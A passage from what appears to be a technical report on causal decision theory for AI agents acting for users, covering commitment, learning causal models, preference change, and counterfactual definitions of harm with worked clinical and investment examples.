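(Mishra and colleagues' text gives player 1 a utility of 2 for the secret switch to B, but their payoffs give 1.)

The last row is player 1's best commitment. If player 1 plays T with probability p, player 2 gets p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so she is willing to choose R if p is at most 2/3. Player 1 then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is highest at p = 2/3. At that point player 2 is indifferent between L and R, but if p were slightly smaller, she would strictly prefer R.

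The commitment has to be binding, because once player 2 has settled on R, player 1 would prefer to play T for certain and get 4. If player 2 suspects this will happen, she goes back to L.

If player 2 is the user and player 1 is her agent, the agent's commitment can help or hurt her. A visible commitment to B raises her utility from 1 to 2, but the commitment that is best for the agent lowers it to 0.67.

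An ordinary intervention changes only one mechanism, so it describes the secret change. In the visible case, player 2's decision rule changes too, even though no arrow leads from player 1's action to hers. Mishra and colleagues therefore use a graph with an extra node for each mechanism. An arrow from player 1's policy to player 2's shows that her best policy depends on his. An intervention on his policy can affect hers through this arrow only if it is made before she chooses. An analyst who estimated player 2's behaviour from past games and held it fixed would predict 1.5 for the even mix, which is wrong if she hears about the mix.

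Some people may know about an intervention while others do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. In equilibrium, both defect and serve four years in total. Mishra and colleagues suppose that the authorities offer to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Cooperation is now a reasonable choice for her, while Bob still defects. If she tosses a coin to decide, the expected total rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years, although the only change to the rules was a more generous reward.

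A game may also have more than one equilibrium after an intervention. Another of their examples is a hiring game in which a job is worth 5 to a worker and going to university lowers a hard-working worker's utility by 1. If an intervention makes every worker hard-working, the firm may hire everybody, so the worker skips university and gets 5. It may instead hire only graduates, so she goes to university and gets 4. Neither side has a reason to change in either case, so the model does not give a single expected utility for the worker. We would need to know which equilibrium people will reach, or report the range.

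## Where the causal model and the utilities come from

In every calculation so far, we assumed a causal model and a utility function. A real agent has to learn the model from data, experts or its own experiments, and the user's utilities from what she says and does. A more basic question is why anyone should compare actions by combining a causal model with utilities.

### Deriving a causal model from preferences

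Decision theorists answer such questions with representation theorems. A representation theorem proves that if a person's preferences among her options satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility. Savage's theorem, for example, derives both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, derive the causal model as well.

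Their decision-maker ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the patient has a fever, give the drug; otherwise do nothing". Her causal beliefs show up as indifference. Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, she is indifferent between giving the drug and giving the drug while also making the patient recover by magic. She sees no benefit in the magic, so she presumably believes that the drug is enough. The theorem has five axioms:

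- Cancellation: her preferences between conditional actions depend only on the cases in which the actions differ. If she likes "treat only patients with a fever" at least as much as "treat everyone", she must like "treat nobody" at least as much as "treat only patients without a fever". Both comparisons turn on whether to treat patients without a fever.
- Model uniqueness: once the noise variables have their values, she regards at most one combination of values for the other variables as possible. She may be unsure about the noise, but not about the mechanisms.
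- Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable takes some value.
- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: the variables do not affect one another in a loop.

Halpern and Piermont prove that her preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a causal model, a probability distribution over the noise and a utility function such that she always prefers the action with the higher expected utility.

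More than one causal model may fit the same preferences. If a patient does not care about the colour of her hair, we cannot tell from her choices whether she believes that the drug turns hair grey. Her preferences determine the mechanisms, for all the noise states she considers possible, if and only if a stronger form of definiteness holds. Under this condition, only one value of each of the other variables passes the indifference test after each intervention.

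Even then, the probabilities may remain undetermined, because the utility function in this theorem can depend on the noise. Suppose a drug helps people with a certain gene and harms everyone else, and a woman doesn't know whether she has the gene. If she assigns a probability of 0.5 to having it, and values the help at 1 and the harm at −0.5, her expected gain from the drug is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the probability is instead 0.8 and the values are 0.625 and −1.25, both products are the same. She would make the same choices in either case, even if she could make the treatment depend on a test for the gene.

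Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, avoids this problem by separating interventions from bets. The decision-maker first chooses which variables to set and then bets money on the others. One variable causes another if changing the first, with all the rest held fixed by intervention, changes how she bets on the second. In Schenone's example, Alex would bet that Mr Kane earns over $100,000 a year if she learned he had a college degree, but not if she learned he had only finished high school. Yet she thinks forcing everyone through college would not raise earnings, because she believes education and earnings are related only through ability.

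Schenone proves that, under some standard conditions on the bets, two further axioms hold if and only if a causal graph represents her beliefs, and that this graph is unique. Roughly, the two axioms make a variable's direct causes the closest sources of information about it. Pearl assumes that a graph can represent causal relations, whereas Schenone derives this from the axioms. Her bets also show how likely she considers each outcome. The result gives a graph and probabilities, but not the mechanisms. It also gives no utility for an unpleasant treatment, because the axioms restrict only bets for money.

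*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) also builds on Savage and defines causes relative to a set of decisions. One practical advantage is that a decision-maker does not need a causal explanation for correlations that make no difference to the decision.

*Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) studies a decision-maker whose environment is assumed to be governed by some causal model, but who does not know which one. Her preferences among a finite set of actions satisfy Savage's axioms if and only if she chooses as though she had a probability for each candidate model and averaged expected utility over the models. The proof takes the probability of each consequence from Savage's theorem and splits it into a belief about the models and a probability of that consequence within each model.

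Her choices do not determine this split. One person may be certain that a drug cures 65 per cent of patients, while another thinks it equally likely that the drug cures 50 or 80 per cent. If they have the same utilities, they make the same choice for a single patient. They may choose differently if more patients will follow, because only the second person expects to learn about the drug's cure rate.

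All these theorems concern one person who acts on her own beliefs and utilities. They show that her preferences are coherent, which they can be even if her beliefs are badly mistaken. In this report's setting, the agent supplies the causal model and the user supplies the utilities. E[U_a | x] may not represent the preferences of either, because the user may believe a different causal model and the agent may have different utilities.

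Combining the two therefore needs a separate justification. A natural one is that the user cares about what happens to her, so she has reason to rely on whoever best understands the effects of each action. This is convincing for a patient with a competent doctor, but much less so if the agent's model is no better than the user's own.

### Averaging over candidate models

If the agent is unsure which causal model is true, it can use Stern's rule from earlier to average the user's expected utility over the candidate models, weighting each model K by its probability P(K).

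Suppose that half of untreated patients recover. With probability p, a new drug raises the recovery rate to 0.8, and otherwise it does nothing. Treatment has a burden of 0.2 whether or not the patient recovers. The expected utilities are

- without treatment: 0.5;
- with treatment: p(0.8 − 0.2) + (1 − p)(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3 + 0.3p.

Treatment is better only if 0.3p is greater than 0.2, so p must exceed 2/3. If p is 0.6, the drug probably works, and an agent that relied on the most probable model would prescribe it. But the expected utility of treatment is only 0.48, so the agent should leave the patient untreated.

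The threshold depends on how bad the action is if the favoured model is wrong. If the drug killed every patient under the alternative model, its expected utility would be 0.8p − 0.2, and p would have to exceed 0.875. A more cautious rule would score each action by its result in the worst candidate model. In the original example, this rule rules out the drug even when p is 0.99, because treatment scores 0.3 in the worst case and no treatment scores 0.5. Averaging seems better here, but it requires reasonable values for P(K).

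We should average the models' expected utilities, not their mechanisms. Suppose a drug works only if the body absorbs it and it then reaches the infection. One model gives each step a probability of 0.2, another gives each step 0.8, and the two models are equally likely. The drug then works with probability 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. If we averaged the probabilities for each step first, we would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

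### Learning by intervening

An agent that will face the same decision again can learn from the results of its actions. *Unintended Consequences* models a decision-maker who is unsure which causal model is true and acts repeatedly. If μ stands for her current probabilities over the models, the value of an action is

V(a, μ) = E_μ[U_a + δ max_a′ V(a′, μ′)],

where μ′ is her updated beliefs after she sees the result, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later utility. The observations make some models more probable by Bayes' rule. If she observes something that is impossible in every model she considers, she abandons them and adopts others.

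We can apply this to the new drug, with p = 0.6 and no discounting. Treating the first patient lowers her expected utility by 0.02. If she recovers, p rises to 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71, which is high enough to treat the next patient. If she dies, p falls to about 0.38 and the agent should stop. Learning from the first patient raises the second patient's expected utility by 0.008. The agent would treat a third patient only if both earlier patients recovered, which raises the third patient's expected utility by 0.018. Treating the first patient therefore raises total expected utility if at least two more patients will follow.

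The experiment is in a user's interest if she faces the decision three times. But if three different users each face it once, the first takes the expected loss and the others benefit. An agent that serves only the first user should not treat her, so learning by intervening raises the question of whose utility counts, even when nobody's preferences change.

Without experiments, a mistaken belief can last forever. If the drug works but the agent starts with p = 0.3 and considers only the present patient, the agent never prescribes it, and the recoveries of untreated patients are no evidence about whether the drug works. Each patient's expected utility is 0.1 lower than it would be with treatment.

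*Unintended Consequences* calls it a steady state when the best action, given current beliefs, produces nothing that changes those beliefs. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises after every ritual, as they expect. They could discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual, which they consider disastrous.

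Agents correct other mistakes after seeing the results of their actions. In another example, the governor of a city in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects this to raise his utility from −2 to −1, because he has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. Some of the bred cobras escape, the population grows and his utility falls to −5. He cannot explain this with his model, so he adopts one that can explain it and withdraws the bounty.

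If there is no randomness, an agent's beliefs always settle into a steady state, provided the true model is among those she would consider after a surprise. With randomness, they may never settle. Suppose she can choose left or right, and each succeeds half the time. She considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and in the other these rates are reversed. If she keeps choosing right, she succeeds half the time and becomes convinced that left is better. She switches to left, which also succeeds half the time, and eventually concludes that right is better. She keeps switching forever because neither of her models is true.

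One response is to allow for the possibility that all the candidate models are wrong. *Unintended Consequences* describes an agent that assigns each action a probability of revealing something unforeseen, and a value to such a discovery. This agent experiments mainly when its familiar options are poor. But it is hard to see where the probability and the value should come from, since the agent cannot describe the possibilities they concern.

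### What a robust agent must have learned

Many agents choose actions without an explicit causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that such an agent must still have learned a causal model in some form if it chooses well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

Dawid's umbrella problem and Pearl's barometer show how we can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet lowers its utility by 1, and carrying the umbrella lowers it by 0.2. We tell the agent that somebody will make the air pressure low with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will keep the day dry. The agent must decide before it sees which has happened.

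If q is 0, the agent leaves the umbrella at home. Suppose it starts to take the umbrella when q reaches 0.25. At that point the two choices are equally good, so 0.25 × P(rain | do(pressure low)) = 0.2, and the probability of rain under low pressure is 0.8. We then repeat this with high pressure. If the agent now switches at q = 0.5, the probability of rain is 0.4, and we can conclude that pressure affects rain. If we push the barometer's needle instead, the agent switches at the same q whether we push it up or down, because the needle has no effect on the weather.

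The proof generalizes this method. It starts with the variables that enter the utility function directly, finds their causes, then finds the causes of those causes, and so on. It assumes that:

- we know the agent's utility function, and it stays the same;
- the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility;
- the best decision depends on the state of the environment;
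- the agent chooses well after every intervention of a certain type on any environment variable, including variables it cannot observe, and after every random mixture of these interventions.

The reconstruction doesn't require the agent to choose perfectly. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it, although we may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, we can use an approximately correct causal model to find a policy with small regret for any of these changes.

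The assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment excludes many of the cases in this report, since a drug affects recovery. We can make the clinic fit by treating the patients' traits as the environment, because treatment does not change who is robust or resistant. But then the rule that determines who recovers becomes part of the utility function, which the theorem assumes is known. The theorem would show that the agent has learned how common each trait is, but not that it has learned what the drug does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* says the theorem should extend to decisions that affect the environment, but does not prove it.

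Later work covers agents that change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model can be extracted from the agent's choices and gives the probability of each next state after each action, which the agent needs to predict the effects of its own behaviour. The model need not describe how the variables within a state affect one another.

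Neither theorem implies that the agent understands what matters to the user. The causal model in the earlier theorem covers only the variables that influence the agent's own utility. A recommender that maximizes watch time must learn what makes people watch, but it could do this perfectly without learning what makes them regret watching.

### Mistaken and uncertain utilities

An agent often has to infer the user's utilities from her choices, which requires knowing what she believes. Suppose a patient refuses a drug that raises her chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent assumes she knows this, it will conclude that the burden of treatment is at least 0.3 for her. But if she thinks the drug has only an even chance of having this effect, her refusal shows only that the burden is at least 0.15. If the burden is in fact 0.2, treatment would leave her better off by 0.1, and the agent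 should explain how well the drug works instead of attributing her refusal to her preferences.

Small errors in the estimated utilities do limited harm. If the agent's estimate of the user's utility is off by at most η for every outcome, its estimate of each action's expected utility is also off by at most η. The expected utility of the action it selects is then at most 2η below that of the best action. It is hard to ensure that the bound holds for outcomes the user has never experienced or thought about.

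The agent can also be uncertain about the utility function and average over the possibilities, as it does with causal models. Suppose the burden is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.52. Treatment then changes her expected utility by 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so the agent should not treat her without knowing more. If it can ask her first, it will treat her only if the burden is 0.10. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, which is the value of asking.

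Averaging over utility functions requires a common scale. In this example, surviving untreated has utility 1 and dying untreated has utility 0, whatever the burden. If we instead gave the worst outcome, dying after treatment, utility 0 in each case and kept surviving untreated at 1, the possible gains of 0.20 and −0.22 would become 0.20/1.10 = 0.18 and −0.22/1.52 = −0.14. Their average would change from −0.01 to +0.02, so the agent would treat her. Averaging over causal models does not have this problem, because every model uses the same utility function.

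### Actions that change what the user wants

Richens and colleagues set aside the case where the user's utility function changes. An SCM can represent this case by including a variable θ that records which utility function she has. The action affects θ, and the model can predict θ after each action, but it cannot determine which utility function to use in the evaluation.

Suppose an assistant can keep its user's data private, share it with a company for her convenience, or first persuade her to stop caring about privacy and then share it. Her present utility function assigns 0.8 to privacy and 0.3 to sharing. After persuasion, her new function would assign 0.5 to privacy and 0.9 to sharing. Suppose also that we can put the two functions on the same scale.

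| Whose utility counts | Leave private | Share | Persuade and share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| her function before the action | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| her function after persuasion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the function she ends up with | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| equal weight to present and later selves | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Using the utility function she has before the action removes any incentive for the agent to make her easier to please. It also allows changes she wants, as when a smoker asks for help losing her taste for cigarettes. But it gives no weight to values she has not yet acquired. A student who finds music dull may be glad years later that somebody taught her to enjoy it, even though the lessons were a waste of time by her earlier utility function.

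Evaluating actions by the function she ends up with gives those later values full weight, but it makes persuasion the best option in the table. An agent that followed this rule would look for preferences that are easy to satisfy and try to produce them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise based on a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. The last row of the table applies this to her present and later selves. With equal weights, the assistant leaves her data private, but it would persuade her if her later self had more than 5/6 of the weight. The proposal requires weights for the selves and a common scale for their utilities.

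Another option is to use the utility function she would have had under the default policy. This lets her tastes develop as they would have without the agent, and gives the agent no credit for steering them. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. But the answer depends on the default, and a default full of advertising may shape her preferences as much as the agent would.

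A stricter rule permits an action only if it is at least as good as the default according to both her current and her later utility function. It needs no common scale because it never compares one function with the other. It would forbid the assistant from persuading her and sharing the data, since her current function ranks this below privacy. It would also forbid the music lessons if she finds them dull now.

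Some philosophers would instead ask what she would want if she were well informed and had time to reflect. This standard could justify the lessons and rule out manipulation. But nobody can observe those preferences, and an agent that has to predict them may conclude that she would want the option it already favours.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when an AI system can influence its users' preferences. Each one either allowed influence that users might not want or made the system too cautious. For an assistant that talks to its user all day, too much caution seems the smaller risk. The assistant can leave her preferences alone unless she asks for help changing them, and she can still take up a new interest, such as music, on her own.

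## What equal expected utilities can hide: harm and benefit

In the clinic with two drugs, treatments 1 and 2 each save 80 per cent of patients, so they have equal expected utility if patients care only about survival. But treatment 2, unlike treatment 1, kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. Richens, Beard and Thompson write in *First do no harm* (2022), the April version of *Counterfactual harm*, that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason.

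### Comparing a patient with herself

Under the standard philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. To make this calculable, Richens and colleagues take "had nobody performed it" to mean that the default policy would have run instead.

Fix a context x and a noise state ε, including the noise behind the default policy's choice. The mechanisms then determine what happens to the user after do(A = a) and what would have happened to her under the default. Write u for her utility in the first case and u* for her utility in the second. For this noise state,

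- the harm is max(0, u* − u);
- the benefit is max(0, u − u*).

In each noise state, at most one of harm and benefit is positive. The expected harm E[h | a, x] and the expected benefit E[b | a, x] are their averages over the noise states, weighted by P(ε).

Suppose the default is no treatment and patients care only about survival. A patient's harm is 1 if she dies after treatment but would have recovered without it. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because robust patients recover with it too, while Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic.

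| Action | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Change in expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| treatment 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| treatment 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | +0.3 |

One can also ask how much harm an action did once the outcome is known. We then average only over the noise states that fit what happened:

h(a, x, y) = Σ_a\* Σ_y\* P(a\*, y\* | x, y_a) max(0, U(a\*, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)),

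where a\* and y\* are the action and outcome that would have occurred under the default. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, and the chance that she was also robust is 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. If she dies after treatment 1, the harm is zero, because the disease would have killed her anyway.

These figures depend on the utility function. If it includes the treatment burdens described earlier, treatment 1 harms the 70 per cent of patients whose survival it doesn't affect by 0.05 each. Its expected harm is then 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and its expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.

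### Why the difference equals the change in expected utility

In both rows of the table, benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

E[U_a | x] − E[U | x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

For any two numbers u and u*,

max(0, u − u*) − max(0, u* − u) = u − u*,

because one of the two terms on the left is zero and the other is the size of the gap. So in every noise state, benefit minus harm is u − u*. Averaging over the noise states gives E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] on the left. On the right, the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, which is E[U_a | x] − E[U | x].

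That last step removes all information about which patients gain and which lose. If one action has 0.1 more expected harm than another and also 0.1 more expected benefit, the two actions have the same expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to trade harm for benefit one for one.

An action that changes nothing on average can still do a lot of harm. If everyone gets treatment 1 by default, switching to treatment 2 leaves survival at 80 per cent, but 16 per cent of patients (0.8 × 0.2) die who would have lived under treatment 1, and another 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8) live who would have died.

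### Penalising harm

Richens and colleagues propose that the agent maximise a harm-penalised utility,

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y),

where the number λ is the agent's harm aversion. By the decomposition above, the expected value of V is

E[U | x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x].

The agent will accept an extra unit of expected harm only if expected benefit rises by at least 1 + λ units. With λ = 0 it maximises expected utility as before, and with λ below zero it would seek harm.

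Treatment 1 still scores 0.8 in the clinic and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If treatment 2 were the only drug available, the agent would prescribe it for any λ below 3, because 0.8 − 0.1λ would then be above 0.5.

For the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues measure harm relative to a dose of zero. They derive a formula for models in which one normally distributed noise term drives the outcome under both the action and the default. Let m be the gain in expected utility over the default, and let s be the gap between the standard deviations of the two outcomes. With U = y,

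E[h | a, x] = s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−m/s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −m/s.

At 19.3 mg a day, the dose with the highest expected utility, m is 10.4 points and s is about 3.95, which gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Because this is so small, a penalty has to be large to have much effect. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg, expected harm falls to about 0.001 points, and the average improvement falls by less than 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues also report that cutting harm by 90 per cent reduces the drug's effect by 2 per cent, which corresponds to a dose of about 16.3 mg by the formula.

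The percentages are impressive partly because the harm is small to begin with. They also rest on assumptions that the trials could not test. In the model, the remaining noise ε_0 has the same value for a patient at every dose, so it cancels when we compare her with her untreated self. If it varied with the dose, the expected harm would be larger. No trial observes the same patient with and without the drug under identical conditions, so the spread of individual responses comes from the model.

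### Three assistants for Alice

The same formula applies to the earlier example of Alice and her AI assistant. If the default is to leave her investment alone, it gives these figures in dollars:

| Option | Average return | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leave alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| multiply by 20 | 2,000 | 2,058 | 158 |
| add $10 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| cancel | 80 | 31 | 51 |

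(An appendix by Richens and colleagues implies a harm of $31 for cancelling, because of a sign error. The correction doesn't change what any of the assistants choose.)

As we saw, an assistant that maximises the average return multiplies by 20, and one that penalises variance never adds the $10. A third assistant maximises the average return minus λ times the expected harm. It multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and otherwise adds the $10. It never cancels, since adding the $10 gives a higher return than cancelling and does no harm.

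Variance includes losses that Alice would have suffered anyway, whereas the third assistant counts only the losses that it causes.

But an assistant can be averse to harm without being averse to risk. With λ = 5, the third assistant still multiplies Alice's investment by 20, even if a large loss would ruin her.

### Objectives that lead to needless harm

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by choosing a better objective, such as one that scores deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues consider every objective that is the average of some function J(a, x, y), and call these objectives factual because J depends only on what actually happens.

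They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility for the user and a strictly lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful in the clinic because treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful if some policy that maximises it takes a strictly harmful action. Their three results concern what happens after a shift in the environment that changes only the mechanism or noise of the outcome:

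- Harm-penalised utility with λ above zero is never strictly harmful, in any environment. If another action had no less utility and less harm, it would have a higher score.
- The user's own expected utility is strictly harmful after some shift, provided that the ranges of her utility under the default action and at least one other action overlap.
- Every factual objective is strictly harmful after some shift, provided that these ranges overlap for the default action and two others.

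A second clinic shows why the last result holds. Suppose the two drugs exchange mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now kills allergic patients and treatment 2 merely fails in resistant ones. The survival rates are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 in both clinics, so any J gives each treatment the same average score in the second clinic as in the first. A J that favours treatment 1 leads to needless deaths in the second clinic, and one that favours treatment 2 leads to them in the first. More training on outcomes would not help, because their distribution is the same in both clinics. The general proof similarly changes how an action's outcome is related to the default's outcome while keeping both distributions fixed.

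The theorems prove that a bad shift exists, but not how likely it is or how much harm would follow. The result about expected utility also applies only to exact ties, since an action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility. Breaking ties in favour of the default would avoid the harmful choice in the proof's example.

Taken literally, the result about factual objectives has an exception. An agent whose objective gives 1 for the default action and 0 for everything else never does harm relative to the default. The proof avoids this case by restricting the agent's options, for instance to two actions other than the default. An agent that always takes the default has little practical use because it never benefits anyone, but the exception limits the theorem to agents that sometimes have reason to depart from the default.

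The guarantee for harm-penalised utility assumes the agent knows the causal model. An agent that believed it was in the first clinic when it was in the second would choose the more harmful drug with either kind of objective.

### What trials can reveal about harm

An agent cannot learn which clinic it is in from a randomised trial, because the results are the same for both drugs: 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated ones survive. The patients whom the drug harms would survive untreated and die treated. They make up at most 20 per cent of all patients, because only 20 per cent die when treated, and there may be none. The expected harm is therefore between 0 and 0.2, and the expected benefit, which is 0.3 higher, is between 0.3 and 0.5. These bounds are the same for both drugs, and a larger trial would not narrow them.

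Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that the bounds from a trial shrink to a single number only if the outcome of treatment or of no treatment is certain. Background information can make one of these outcomes certain. If the trial of treatment 2 also recorded who was allergic, the data would show that all allergic patients die when treated, half of them survive untreated, and no other patients die when treated. The expected harm would then have to be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But a doctor who can test for the allergy should use the result to choose the treatment, which raises survival to 96 per cent. The doctor then no longer needs to know how harmful treatment 2 is for an untested patient.

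Records of ordinary practice can also narrow the bounds. In the clinic where the doctor sees a sign, each treatment saves half of patients if everyone gets it, and the doctor's choices save 90 per cent. Suppose that treatment 2 is the default action and we want to know how many patients treatment 1 would harm. The trial alone allows anything from 0 to 50 per cent. But a patient who recovers under the doctor's choice and would die with treatment 1 must have received treatment 2, so treatment 1 would harm her. At least 90 − 50 = 40 per cent of patients are in this position, and the true figure is 50 per cent. The bound requires the patients in the trial and in the records to come from the same population. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain it in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* and trace it to Tian and Pearl (2000).

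If the exact harm is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using its upper bound in the penalty. The agent then never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows, but it can reject a treatment that causes no harm, such as treatment 1. With λ = 2, treatment 1 would score 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, below the 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent would leave patients untreated. Thirty more patients in every hundred would die as a result.

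For some preferences about harm, trial data are enough to determine the best action. Patients fall into four groups: those whom treatment saves, those whom it harms, those who live either way and those who die either way. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a condition called gain equality, which holds if the value of treating a saved patient plus the value of treating a harmed one equals the sum of the values for the other two groups. When it holds, the survival rates are all the data needed. Under harm-penalised utility these values are 1, −(1 + λ), 0 and 0, so the condition holds only if λ = 0.

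The additive losses that Koch and Imai study also need only trial data. With two options, such a loss always ranks decision rules the same way as some ordinary loss, but with three or more it can give a ranking that no ordinary loss gives. A trial can therefore support some decisions that depend on counterfactuals. The harm penalty is not additive, because it depends on whether the same patient would recover without treatment and die with it.

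### Should decisions depend on harm at all?

Mueller and Pearl judge treatments by the probability that a patient recovers only if treated and the probability that she recovers only if untreated. In response, Dawid and Senn call this counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under a treatment she never receives, unless the world is completely deterministic. Even if it is, they argue, we cannot use information we don't have.

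Their simplest objection is ethical. Choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate for each patient, given what we know about her, maximises the number of recoveries. If considering harm leads to a different choice, fewer people recover. In their example, 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. Treating everyone therefore leads to 28 more recoveries per hundred patients than treating no one, whatever the probability of harm, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21.

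The same loss occurs in the clinic if only 15 per cent of patients are allergic, so that treatment 2 saves 85 per cent. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and an agent with λ = 1 scores it at 0.775, below the 0.8 for treatment 1. The agent therefore chooses treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred die than would under treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues intend a harm-averse agent to give up some expected utility for a greater reduction in harm, as people do if they think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. This is a coherent moral view, but it may not be the user's. A patient who cares only about surviving should want the drug with the 85 per cent survival rate, so an agent that withholds it is following its own values or its designer's. If she cares about the cause of her death, a positive λ can represent her preferences, but somebody has to ask her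 what it should be.

Sarvet and Stensrud question whether "first, do no harm" requires such an asymmetry. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would save each save one life. They propose a different definition, interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility for patients with the same known characteristics. Neither drug in the clinic is harmful in this sense. They argue that this definition fits medical ethics better, because doctors who use a treatment that did as well as the standard one in trials have met their duty of care, even if some patients do worse on it than they would have otherwise.

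Mueller and Pearl replied that a rational decision-maker should not ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) responded in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* with a general result that the two analyses always agree about whether there is harm. They agree, for example, in the clinic with the sign. The trial and the records together imply that treatment 1 would harm at least 40 per cent of patients, compared with treatment 2. The same data show that if the doctor intends treatment 2, giving treatment 1 instead lowers the chance of recovery from 0.9 to 0.1. An analyst who treats the doctor's intention as a known characteristic therefore finds the harm without counterfactuals.

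Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that supporters and critics of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". The choice between treatments 1 and 2 is presumably not such a setting, because the two have equal survival rates and the choice between them depends on the penalty for harm.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) looks for conditions under which preferences about what might have happened are coherent. Finding them would help answer the charge that such preferences are irrational. It would not supply the missing probabilities or show that a doctor should accept more deaths overall in order to cause fewer deaths.

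### A rival definition

Other critics accept that harm is a causal notion but reject the comparison with a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, yet it seems to have harmed him.

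They use a default utility d, the level that the person could reasonably expect, and a more elaborate test of causation. An action harms someone if

- her utility is below d; and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, we may hold other variables at their actual values while we change the action. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

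Beckers and colleagues also object that comparing an action with a default can hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action counts as harmless because it is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that calling an action the default does not mean it is harmless. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, they would compare it with no treatment.

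They answer the more elaborate test of causation with an example of their own. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. By the counterfactual measure, the officer did not harm the soldier, because the soldier would have died either way. The rival definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not shoot. The soldier would then have lived if the officer had attempted the rescue, so by that definition the officer harmed him.

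This verdict seems wrong for the officer, but the same reasoning gave a verdict that seemed right in Batman's case. Richens and colleagues handle cases like Batman's by counting only the effects that travel along chosen paths in the causal graph. They admit that the choice of paths depends on the question. In one of their examples, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal model, but most people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets the analyst tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing. They acknowledge that their own default utility leaves the analyst a similar choice.

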